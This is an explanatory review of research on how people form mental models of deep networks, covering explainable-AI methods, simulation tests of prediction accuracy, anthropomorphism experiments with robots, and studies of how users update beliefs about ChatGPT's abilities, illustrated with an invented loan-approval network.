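# How people form mental models of deep-learning systems, and why explanations often fail to correct them

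## What is a mental model of an AI system, and how can it be tested?

A mental model of an AI system is the picture a person has of how the system works and uses to predict what it will do. People form mental models of any machine they deal with, mostly without intending to. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use machines, borrowed the concept from psychology. The workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) reports that use of the concept in work on AI has grown steadily since 2018. A neighbouring field, explainable AI (XAI), develops methods for explaining an AI model's output to people. Much of that work rests on the hope that these explanations will improve people's mental models.

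The systems discussed here are deep networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the numbers a little at a time, so that the outputs move closer to the desired ones. After training, the numbers are fixed, and together they determine an output for every input the network could receive. This mapping from inputs to outputs is the network's decision rule. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rule itself. Engineers can print every number in the finished network, but they can't tell from the printout which loan applicants the network will turn away.

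The makers of a deep network can run it, but not on every possible input. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) points out that for a complex task nobody can list all the situations in which a system may fail. So the makers, much like everyone else, try some inputs, look at the outputs, and guess at the rest. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes the auditing of algorithms in the same way. Simpler statistical methods are easier to understand. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US military research agency DARPA, contrasts deep networks with logistic regression, a weighted sum that decision makers can understand and defend to shareholders and regulators.

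### What counts as a mental model

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them to predict events and guide action. Craik required only that a model have the same input-output relations as the thing it represents (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024, *Reasoning about possibilities*). His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecasts the tides but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Philip Johnson-Laird's own theory, which began more than 25 years later as an account of how people understand discourse, also requires a mental model to be iconic, meaning that its structure matches the structure of the situation as far as possible.

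A user might predict a neural network's outputs very well with a rule of thumb that has nothing in common with the network's arithmetic. That rule would be a good mental model by Craik's standard but a poor one by Johnson-Laird's.

The use of the term in human-computer interaction comes mostly from Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models*, which draws on observations of people using pocket calculators. Norman separates the target system, t, from the conceptual model of it, C(t), which is the accurate and complete account that a teacher or engineer draws up. The user's mental model, M(t), is what the user actually has in mind. It is incomplete, it fades when the person stops using the device, and people have trouble "running" it, but it still has to work. The people Norman watched pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem on every calculator, although only one of the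 three types needed clearing. The habit reflected a mostly wrong belief about how the calculators worked, but it gave the right result on every machine and saved people the effort of remembering how the machines differed.

Norman's scheme requires someone to have C(t), an accurate conceptual model of the system. A calculator's manufacturer has one. The engineers of a deep network have an exact account of its arithmetic and training procedure but nothing comparable for its decision rule, so they can't check a user's mental model part by part. They can still compare the mental model's predictions with the network's outputs.

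This makes it important to distinguish knowing how a system works from knowing what it will do. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy use the standard terms "structural model" for knowledge of a system's inner workings and "functional model" for knowledge of its behaviour. They also found studies that treat mental models as analogies, or as pictures of something like a person. The purest functional model is what a US National Academies report, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, calls a surrogate. A surrogate always gives the right output but does not explain how the system produces it. According to the report, people probably never hold one, even for simple devices.

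People can gain structural knowledge of a system without gaining functional knowledge. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that was set up to put one spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions. Half of them watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the software filters them. The second group did better on questions about the mechanism, but their letters contained more errors (a moderate effect, d = 0.67), and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word written. The finding is tentative. A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way, the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the second group included fewer native English speakers,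 though the researchers found no sign that this explained the gap. Perhaps the longer video didn't help people catch errors because knowing that software filters the suggestions doesn't help them recognize which ones contain mistakes.

Sanchez and colleagues list several ways to study a mental model: interviews, thinking aloud, explaining the system back to the researcher, drawing, card sorting, comprehension scales and prediction tests. They warn that these methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is. Interviews show what people can put into words, whereas prediction tests show what they expect to happen, and mistaken expectations are often what cause harm. For example, Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore (a list of files that version-control software should skip), and who may therefore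 send sensitive data to an outside company. Because this belief predicts what the agent will do, a single trial would refute it.

### One refusal, five explanations

An invented example will serve for the kinds of explanation and for the tests. A bank trains a network on its past loans. The network receives four facts about each applicant: yearly income, total debts, years in the current job, and the time at which the form arrived. Suppose that late-night applicants had defaulted more often in the past, and that training built this pattern into the network. Suppose also, as would never be true of a real deep network, that its decision rule has a short form:

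score = income − 2 × debts − 10 if the form arrived after 10 p.m.

Income and debts are in thousands, and the network approves when the score is 10 or more. Years in the job make no difference. Neither the applicants nor the bank's staff know any of this.

An applicant with an income of 42,000, debts of 15,000 and two years in the job applies at 11:30 p.m. The score is 42 − 30 − 10 = 2, and the network rejects the application. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the reasons for a single decision a local explanation, and a description of the system's general patterns a global one. A local explanation of this rejection could take several forms.

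A **feature attribution** gives each input feature a score for how far it pushed the output up or down relative to a baseline. Suppose the baseline is a typical applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000 who applies at noon and scores 20. Relative to that person, the refused applicant's income contributes +2, the debts −10, the late hour −10 and the years in the job 0. These add up to −18, the whole drop from 20 to 2. For a real network, nobody can read such figures off a formula. LIME, a widely used method, estimates them by making many altered copies of the input, recording the network's output on each, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results.

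A **saliency map** is a feature attribution for images. If the network read a scan of the paper form, the map would colour the regions that influenced the output, here the box for debts and the time stamp in the corner. Many such maps don't show whether a region raised or lowered the output.

A **counterfactual explanation** names a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with debts of 11,000, the network would have approved the loan." Attributions don't provide this information. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables, while the people who must decide want to know how the output would change under a feasible intervention. But several counterfactuals are usually correct. In this case, the network would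 also have approved the loan if the applicant had an income of 50,000 or had sent the same form at noon. An applicant who is told only about the debts won't learn about the other two.

An explanation by **similar examples** shows past cases that the network treats as similar to this one, such as an applicant who was also refused, with an income of 45,000, debts of 16,000 and an application sent at 11 p.m. The reader has to work out how the two cases are alike.

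Suppose a language model with this same decision rule handled the form. It could produce a **self-explanation**, its own account in words of why it gave the answer: "The applicant's debts are high for this income, and two years is a short employment record." This explanation is right about the debts, but it is wrong about employment and omits the hour, and a reader could not detect these errors from the wording.

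### Simulation tests

To find out whether any of these improves a mental model, researchers ask people to predict the network's behavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two forms of this test, and most later work follows the versions in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In **forward simulation**, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In **counterfactual simulation**, a person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked people to find the change themselves, but Hase and Bansal found the test easier to run at scale with ready-made changes. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) offers a compromise, a multiple-choice question about which change to the input would alter the model's prediction.

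In either form the result is the simulation accuracy, the share of a person's predictions that match the model's actual outputs. If f(x) is the network's output on input x and h(x) the person's prediction, then over n test inputs

simulation accuracy = (number of inputs where h(x) = f(x)) / n.

Whether the applicant would in fact repay does not enter into it.

Suppose a loan officer has seen a few of the network's decisions and thinks it approves anyone whose debts are below a third of their income. The officer predicts the network's decisions on ten new applications. The officer then reads the feature attribution for an 11:30 p.m. refusal, adds the rule that the network refuses anything after 10 p.m., and predicts the same ten decisions again.

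| | Income | Debts | Arrival | First prediction | Second prediction | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 10 a.m. | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 2 p.m. | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | 36,000 | 14,000 | 11 a.m. | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | 27,000 | 6,000 | 11 p.m. | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | 45,000 | 20,000 | 9 a.m. | refuse | refuse | refuse |
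| 6 | 39,000 | 12,000 | 10:30 p.m. | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | 90,000 | 33,000 | 3 p.m. | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 8 | 24,000 | 9,000 | 1 p.m. | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 9 | 51,000 | 12,000 | 11:15 p.m. | approve | refuse | approve |
| 10 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 4 p.m. | approve | approve | approve |

The officer's predictions match the system's decisions on 7 of 10 applications in the first round, without explanations, and on 8 in the second, with them. The explanations therefore raised simulation accuracy by ten percentage points. They corrected the officer's predictions for applications 4 and 6 but led to a wrong one for application 9, because the officer took a push of −10 to mean automatic rejection. A study that ran only the second round would report a simulation accuracy of 80% with explanations, even though most of that accuracy came from what the officer already knew.

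A simulation test needs a comparison without explanations, and Hase and Bansal found that no earlier evaluation had included one. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and then predicted the same new cases again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) still uses this two-phase design. Its weakness is that people might learn something from studying the examples a second time, even without explanations. Measuring that effect would require a separate control group that restudies the examples without explanations.

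People can also score well without a mental model of the network, by answering the question themselves. One of Hase and Bansal's networks predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right 83% of the time, so anyone who gave the true answers would have matched it equally often. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind, so that someone giving the true answers would match the network only half the time.

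An explanation that stays on the screen during the test can give away the answer. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees it beside the test input can simply read the answer. The loan attribution also reveals the score, since adding +2, −10 and −10 to the starting value of 20 gives 2. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies in which people were tested on the same inputs that had been explained to them. In their own forward test, they avoided this by explaining some inputs and testing people on others. In their counterfactual test, the explanation covers only the original input, and half of the changed inputs keep the original output. For example, a person who has read that the network refused the loan because of high debts must predict the decision if the debts fall to 12,000. The score rises to 8, which is still a refusal.

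Sometimes an explanation has no bearing on the changed input. Hase and Bansal had people predict the model's output anyway, so that a very narrow explanation could not score well by applying to a few easy cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023), which brought the test to language models, let people set aside inputs the explanation did not bear on and counted matches only among the rest. Annotators sometimes disagreed about which inputs those were. Given an explanation about other animals' lifespans, some thought it settled how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others thought it did not, because it gave no lifespan for either. The two scoring rules measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

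A low score can also have more than one cause. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned until the prediction round. Norman's point about running a mental model applies here, since a person may have the right model but fail to work it through.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The network refused the application because the form arrived after 10 p.m., and it would have approved the same form at noon. If the bank told the applicant this, the explanation would be correct but would sound like a mistake or a joke. If the bank instead blamed the applicant's having been in the job for only two years, most people would accept the explanation, since lenders do care about steady employment. But it would be false, because this network gives the same output however long the applicant has been in the job.

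Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The job explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the late-hour explanation is the reverse. They describe a design that almost guarantees plausible but unfaithful explanations, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about the model's decisions. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. Language models can have this problem without a separate component. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that these models' self-explanations are plausible by default.

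Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because researchers can ask people whether an explanation seems plausible. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) stresses that the answer depends on who is asked; a fraud investigator, for example, might find the late hour a sensible reason. Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because they cannot observe a network's reasoning in a form they could compare with a written explanation. They rely instead on proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets out.

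Simulation accuracy can serve as one of these proxies, and Hong and Roth treat it as a special case of faithfulness, but it is an imperfect measure of it. Suppose nearly all late-night applicants apply by phone, and the bank explains its late-night refusals with "because you applied by phone", although the network never receives that information. People who believed this explanation would do well at forward simulation on ordinary applications but be wrong about what the network computes. A counterfactual test could catch the error by asking what the network would decide if the same phone application arrived at noon.

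## How do people understand a machine they know little about?

Most people who deal with a deep network have seen only a few of its outputs and know nothing about its training, but they still form expectations about what it will do. They often use folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behavior by beliefs, desires and intentions. A refused loan applicant might say that the bank's computer "thinks I'm a bad risk" and expect it to favor someone with fewer debts. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake or a reasonable way to predict machines. Most of their experiments have used robots, usually shown in photographs, so the results apply to deep networks only indirectly.

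### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. His example was a chess-playing computer.

A person who takes the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the current through every circuit to work out the next move. The method would work even if the machine had a loose wire, but nobody could keep track of so many variables.

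Someone taking the design stance ignores the machine's physics and predicts its behavior from how it is supposed to function. With a copy of the chess program, they could work out its reply to any move by following its instructions by hand, provided that the machine was working properly. Dennett noted that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

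That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player treats the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win. The player looks for the computer's best move and predicts that the computer will make it. If the computer's queen is under attack and can move to a safe square, the player expects the computer to move it there. This requires some skill at chess but no knowledge of circuits or code.

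The design stance helps even less with a deep network than it did with Dennett's chess computer, because nobody wrote the network's decision rule. Following the network's arithmetic by hand would be a very slow way of running it, and a loan applicant can't do even that. But anyone can reason that a lender wants its money back, that people with heavy debts may not repay, and that the network will therefore refuse them.

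Someone who reasons this way need not believe that the network has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four questions that researchers often conflate: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing mental states helps people predict them. When Donald Duck chases the chipmunks who stole his popcorn, viewers make sense of the chase by attributing anger to him, though they know a drawing can't be angry. People may likewise describe a robot's behavior in mental terms but deny, when asked directly, that it has a mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, finds that few experiments on human-robot interaction explicitly study whether people think robots really have minds.

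### Why people describe machines in mental terms

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people will describe even simple moving shapes as if they were alive. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with an opening. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings that chased, fought or hid. Since the shapes had no faces or limbs, people must have been responding to the way they moved.

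The three-factor theory of Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, in *On Seeing Human* (2007), tries to explain when people anthropomorphize, or attribute human characteristics to things that aren't human. Anthropomorphism is broader than the intentional stance because it includes attributing traits and feelings that play no part in predicting behavior. The first factor is knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, and a humanlike feature brings that knowledge to mind. The other two factors are the wish to understand and deal effectively with one's surroundings and the wish for company. The theory therefore predicts more anthropomorphism when people expect to deal with a machine repeatedly, and when they are lonely. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, summarize evidence for both predictions, along with findings that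 machines seem to have more of a mind when their behavior is hard to predict.

Language models have many humanlike features. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 ChatGPT responses from a public collection of chats, plus responses to 100 prompts they designed to bring out humanlike language. They sorted the humanlike language they found into 17 kinds, including references to thinking ("I think the prompt..."), apologies, and cheerfulness ("Glad you enjoyed it!"). The study can't show how common such language is, because the researchers chose half of the 2,000 responses for containing words like "I" and "you", and the coders used broad criteria, counting "I see" as a reference to having a body. The models were also from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. But the examples are ordinary enough to show that users encounter humanlike language without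 looking for it.

People use mental language differently depending on what they want to explain. According to Bertram Malle, they first sort behavior into intentional and unintentional. In research with Joshua Knobe, he found that people call an action intentional when the agent wants an outcome, believes the action will lead to it, intends to act, has the skill to do so, and is aware of what it is doing. People explain unintentional behavior by its causes, as in "she slipped because the floor was wet." They explain intentional behavior mainly by reasons, the beliefs and desires that led the agent to act, as in "she mopped the floor because guests were coming." They may also mention where the reasons came from, such as her upbringing, or what made the action possible.

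"Because guests were coming" contains no mental verb, but it works as a reason only if she knew about the guests. This makes people's explanations of machines hard to interpret. "The network refused because the debts were too high" could mean that high debts caused the output, as a wet floor causes a fall. It could also mean that the network took the debts into account and decided against the applicant. The sentence is the same either way. (Alon Jacovi and colleagues have applied these folk concepts to the explanations that AI systems produce.)

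### Experiments with robots

If people use folk psychology for machines, they should judge a robot's behavior much as they judge a person's. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) tested this with 90 university students in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*. The students saw eight captioned pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, doing things such as mopping the floor, burning the cake or lying about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. They rated each behavior on seven-point scales for how intentional, controllable and desirable it was, and then rated how plausibly each of seven kinds of cause explained it.

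Students rated the person's and the robot's behavior as almost equally intentional, averaging 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. They thought the person had somewhat more control (4.61 against 4.08, a small effect). Across the seven causes and eight behaviors, their ratings for the person and the robot differed significantly in only twelve cases, nine of which concerned goals or dispositions. In five of the eight pictures, they found a disposition less plausible as a cause of the robot's behavior than of the person's, perhaps because the Swedish word in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait". They also saw the robot's mishaps as slightly more purposeful. For example, they thought a conscious goal was a poor explanation for burning the cake in both cases, but rated it 2.3 for the robot and 1.4 for the person.

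The captions, though, had already described the robot in human terms. Saying that Ellis "lies" implies an intention. The study therefore shows that people will accept a description of a robot in mental terms, but not that they would choose one themselves.

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical description, which mentioned something such as calibration, and a mental one, which mentioned something such as curiosity. The average rating was 40.73 on a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), a modest lean toward the mechanical. Of the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned mechanical overall and 27 leaned mental, and their individual answers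 tended toward the ends of the scale rather than the middle.

Average scores also varied by story, from 10 to 78. The presence of a person may be one reason. In the published scores, the eleven stories that show iCub with one person average about 54, while the 21 that show no person average about 35. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two stories with two people average only 29. Marchesi and colleagues found no sign that the number of people mattered, but they tested which answers varied together and did not compare these averages. They also had no human comparison, and when they tried to make one, participants found it very strange to read mechanical descriptions of a person. So we don't know how far 40.73 is from the score a human being would get.

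Maartje de Graaf and Malle (2019) let people explain robot and human behavior in their own words, so that the study would not suggest mental descriptions to them. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), which reuses their materials, describes how they had looked for suitable behaviors in earlier studies. Some participants read about a human and others about a robot doing the same thing, such as nursing a sick boy in hospital, and everyone rated how intentional, desirable and surprising the behavior was. People judged some behaviors alike for both agents and others differently. The behaviors judged alike are more useful for comparing explanations, because any difference in how people explain them is more likely to come from the agent than from the act. De Graaf and Malle found that people used the same kinds of explanation for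 robots as for humans, including beliefs and desires, but at somewhat different rates.

More recent work also suggests that people expect a robot to explain its actions in mental terms, even when it looks little like a person. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in Britain one of three household robots. On a 100-point scale of human likeness, Toyota's one-armed HSR scores about 10, the small humanoid Nao 46, and Nadine, which closely resembles a woman, 97. Participants wrote the explanations they would expect their robot to give for ten chores. Most of the 1,800 explanations referred to mental capacities whichever robot people saw, and the number rose with human likeness. People mentioned perceiving, wanting and thinking, but rarely feelings.

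The figures depend on a broad definition. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire. That follows Malle's reasoning, but a thermostat's owner can say "the room was cold" and mean only that the cold triggered the thermostat. Some of these explanations were probably about causes rather than perceptions or desires.

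Results differ when researchers ask people directly about minds. Martini and colleagues had 160 people rate a series of faces that changed in steps from a mechanical robot to a humanoid robot and then to a human. The questions included whether each face looked alive, seemed to have a mind, and would feel pain. The ratings hardly changed between the two robots and rose only once human features appeared. Thellman and Ziemke also cite an experiment in which people preferred to say that a robot "identified the location" of a box rather than that it "knew" where the box was. These findings are compatible with those of Kopecka and Such if people explain robots in mental terms without believing that the robots have minds, as Dennett's account allows.

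Even people who work with AI disagree about how to describe it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, 13 of them in both years, and analyzed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts. Half of the interviewees who gave their experience had spent five years or more in the field. The study identified three main debates, including whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker. In 2023 one professional dismissed the coworker idea as "a marketing ploy", while another was willing to call a chatbot "an early proto-entity".

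Anthis and colleagues argue that this debate treats two questions as one. Other researchers separate how much the machine does by itself from how much the user is involved, whereas the interviewees mostly placed systems on a single scale from tool to coworker. Someone who thinks of a coding agent as "just a tool" may be right that it has no feelings and still underestimate what it will do unprompted. The interviews predate today's agents, so they are better evidence of how people reason than of what professionals now think.

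### Error or useful shortcut?

Folk psychology can mispredict a network whether or not the network has a mind. In Dennett's recipe, the predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then assumes that it will act rationally. Shared experience makes these guesses fairly reliable for other people, but each can be wrong for a network. The bank wants its loans repaid, but training pushed the network toward reproducing patterns in past loans, which is a different goal. Someone who reasoned from the bank's goal would wrongly expect years in the job to matter and the late hour not to.

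One professional whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, said that systems like these probably have no overarching goal, so "you can't put yourself in its shoes." If he is right, people trying to predict what such a system will do have nothing stable to reason from. Even when a system has a goal, the assumption that it pursues that goal rationally needs examining. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that research on robots has a gap here, which psychological work on how people attribute rationality to one another could help fill.

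Folk psychology may also make people feel that they understand more than they do. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner argue that people overrate their understanding of human decision makers more than their understanding of algorithms, though both are opaque to them. Using a method from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, they had people rate how well they understood a decision process, try to explain it, and then rate their understanding again. Trying to explain the process lowered people's ratings more when the decision maker was human. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because people project their sense of how they would make the decision onto other humans more readily than onto algorithms.

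This weakens a common complaint about algorithms, since a loan officer's reasons may be no more accessible than a network's. But it also suggests that humanlike wording could mislead users of a language model. If the wording encourages them to project their own reasoning onto the model, they may feel that they understand it without predicting it any better. This is an inference, because Bonezzi and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not how well they could predict one. People also project when they expect a machine to struggle with whatever they find hard. Yang and colleagues have built projection into a formal model of how people interpret explanations.

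One defense of the shortcut is that neither of the other stances is practical for a large network. Training also makes the intentional stance useful, because on inputs like the training examples, asking what someone good at the task would do should often lead to the right prediction. In the invented example, the loan officer first guessed that the network applied a simple limit on debts relative to income, as a cautious lender might. That guess matched the network on six of the seven daytime applications but only one of the three that arrived after 10 p.m.

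The shortcut's value also depends on what else the user knows. Thellman and Ziemke compare the chess computer with a thermostat. A person can say that the thermostat wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has fallen, but this adds nothing if they already know that it switches on the heating when the room gets cold. People can also change stance when one stops working. In an example from Marchesi and colleagues, a phone's owner treats the beep of a new message as a design feature, but when the voice assistant gets an answer wrong, the owner asks it why it is so stupid.

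On this view, folk psychology is no more an error than any other rule of thumb, but it matters where it fails. It can fail when people predict what a machine perceives. Thellman and Ziemke imagine a busy street with three robots: the first can detect objects behind walls, the second can't see through glass, and the third senses roughly what a person does. A pedestrian who assumes that all three see what a human would see will mispredict the first two. A similar problem arises with the loan network, which receives the time of arrival, something an applicant would never think of it as "seeing", but not the applicant's explanation for the debts.

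The false-belief task, from child psychology, tests whether people can work out what another agent believes. The agent sees an object in one place, someone moves it while the agent is away, and the participant predicts where the agent will look for it. The right answer is the old place, because the agent doesn't know about the move. Healthy adults find this easy when the agent is a person, but *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) found that some got it wrong when the agent was a robot. They may have been unsure what a robot would notice or remember.

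People may also wrongly assume that a robot has beliefs about what others are thinking. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. About 19% explained Pepper's behavior by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have beliefs of this kind, because robots act mainly on information about objects and events around them. The participants who attributed this belief to Pepper were less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a later task about dividing resources.

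Folk psychology therefore becomes unreliable when a user wrongly guesses what the machine receives as input or what its training rewarded. It is unclear how often this happens, because very few experiments have checked people's predictions. In 2019 Thellman and Ziemke described the usefulness of the intentional stance toward robots as largely unassessed. Most studies since Heider and Simmel's, including those by Marchesi and colleagues and by Kopecka and Such, record how people describe or explain behavior that has already happened.

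How people explain a machine's behavior may not show how they will predict it. In two studies with animated shapes, Harris (2020) found that people anthropomorphized more when explaining harmful behavior than when explaining helpful behavior, but the pattern reversed when they predicted what the shapes would do next. Someone who says the network "took against" an applicant may therefore not use that idea when predicting its next decision.

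To help settle the dispute, Thellman and Ziemke suggest telling people in advance what a robot can and can't sense, then testing whether their predictions improve. For the loan network, this would mean giving applicants the list of its four inputs. An applicant who saw time of arrival on the list could still think of the network as a cautious lender, but would have a reason to ask why a lender would need the time.

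## What do people conclude from a machine's successes and mistakes?

Most people judge what an AI system can do from the few answers they have seen it get right or wrong. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a calculus problem and then miscount the letters in a word has conflicting evidence about its ability. The miscount would be worrying in a person, since adults who can do calculus can also count, but it may mean much less in a chatbot if chatbots make mistakes on different kinds of problems than people do.

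In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake they would forgive in a human adviser. In other studies, people preferred algorithms to human judgment. These results may conflict partly because people consider which tasks a machine fails at, as well as how many.

### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge a machine much as a teacher judges a pupil. The teacher assumes that each pupil has a single level of ability in mathematics and each problem has a level of difficulty. The teacher expects abler pupils to do at least as well as weaker ones on every problem, and every pupil to do at least as well on easier problems as on harder ones. The teacher also treats a success as stronger evidence of high ability when the problem is harder, and a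 failure as stronger evidence of low ability when the problem is easier. Dreyfuss and Raux call this the ability model. Testing agencies score standardized tests with statistical models that have the same properties.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a person thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to have high or low ability, and expects these success rates:

| | High ability | Low ability |
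|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 95% | 70% |
| Hard task | 60% | 10% |

Before the chatbot attempts a task, it is equally likely to have high or low ability. A high-ability chatbot would fail an easy task 5% of the time and a low-ability one 30% of the time, so after such a failure, Bayes' rule puts the chance of high ability at 5 / (5 + 30), or 14%. On a hard task, the failure rates are 40% and 90%, so the chance after a failure is 40 / (40 + 90), or 31%. Success raises the chance of high ability from 50% to only 58% on an easy task, but to 86% on a hard one.

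The new belief about ability then affects what the person expects on every other task. Before seeing the chatbot try any task, this person would have given it a 35% chance of succeeding on a hard one. That estimate drops to 25% after the chatbot fails a hard task and to 17% after it fails an easy one.

So far there is no mistake in the reasoning. The trouble starts when the person takes "easy" to mean easy for people. This is a form of projection, in which someone uses human judgment or performance as the default guess about a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as

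perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1. They derive the formula from a person who starts with what people find hard and adjusts as hints come in about the machine. The less reliable the hints, the larger λ is, so a newcomer should project more than an expert.

Now suppose that human difficulty has no bearing on this chatbot's success. If it is strong, it gets 80% of all tasks right, easy or hard, and if it is weak, 50%. Any failure then lowers the chance that it is strong to 20 / (20 + 50), or 29%. A user who projects human difficulty onto the chatbot will be too pessimistic after it fails an easy task. The user will put that chance at 14% and expect the chatbot to solve the next hard task 17% of the time, when the correct figure is 59%. After the chatbot solves a hard task, the same user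 will be too optimistic, expecting it to solve an easy task 91% of the time, when the correct figure is 68%.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people was a poor predictor of an AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for pupils from fourth grade to high school and had adults recruited online answer them. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that almost everyone solved.

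In the main experiment, 911 people made predictions about ChatGPT and another 222 made them about a randomly chosen person. Everyone solved ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right, with small payments for accuracy. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and neither group heard about the other.

People expected ChatGPT to do worse on the math problems that humans find hard. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest and 65% for the hardest, but its real success rate hardly varied, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. A second group's predictions about other people fell roughly twice as steeply with difficulty. People seem to have treated ChatGPT as a person who is good at math. Dreyfuss and Raux found that this explains the difference better than the idea that people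 only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Among the tenth of the second group who thought most highly of their fellow humans, predictions fell at nearly the same rate as those about ChatGPT.

Next, participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on one hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem, and predicted again. The other problem was either very easy or very hard. Beliefs changed as the ability model predicts, but more clearly after successes than after failures. The published estimates imply that success on a very hard problem raised predictions by about 13 percentage points more than success on a very easy one, while failure on a very easy problem lowered them by only about 5 points more than failure on a very hard one.

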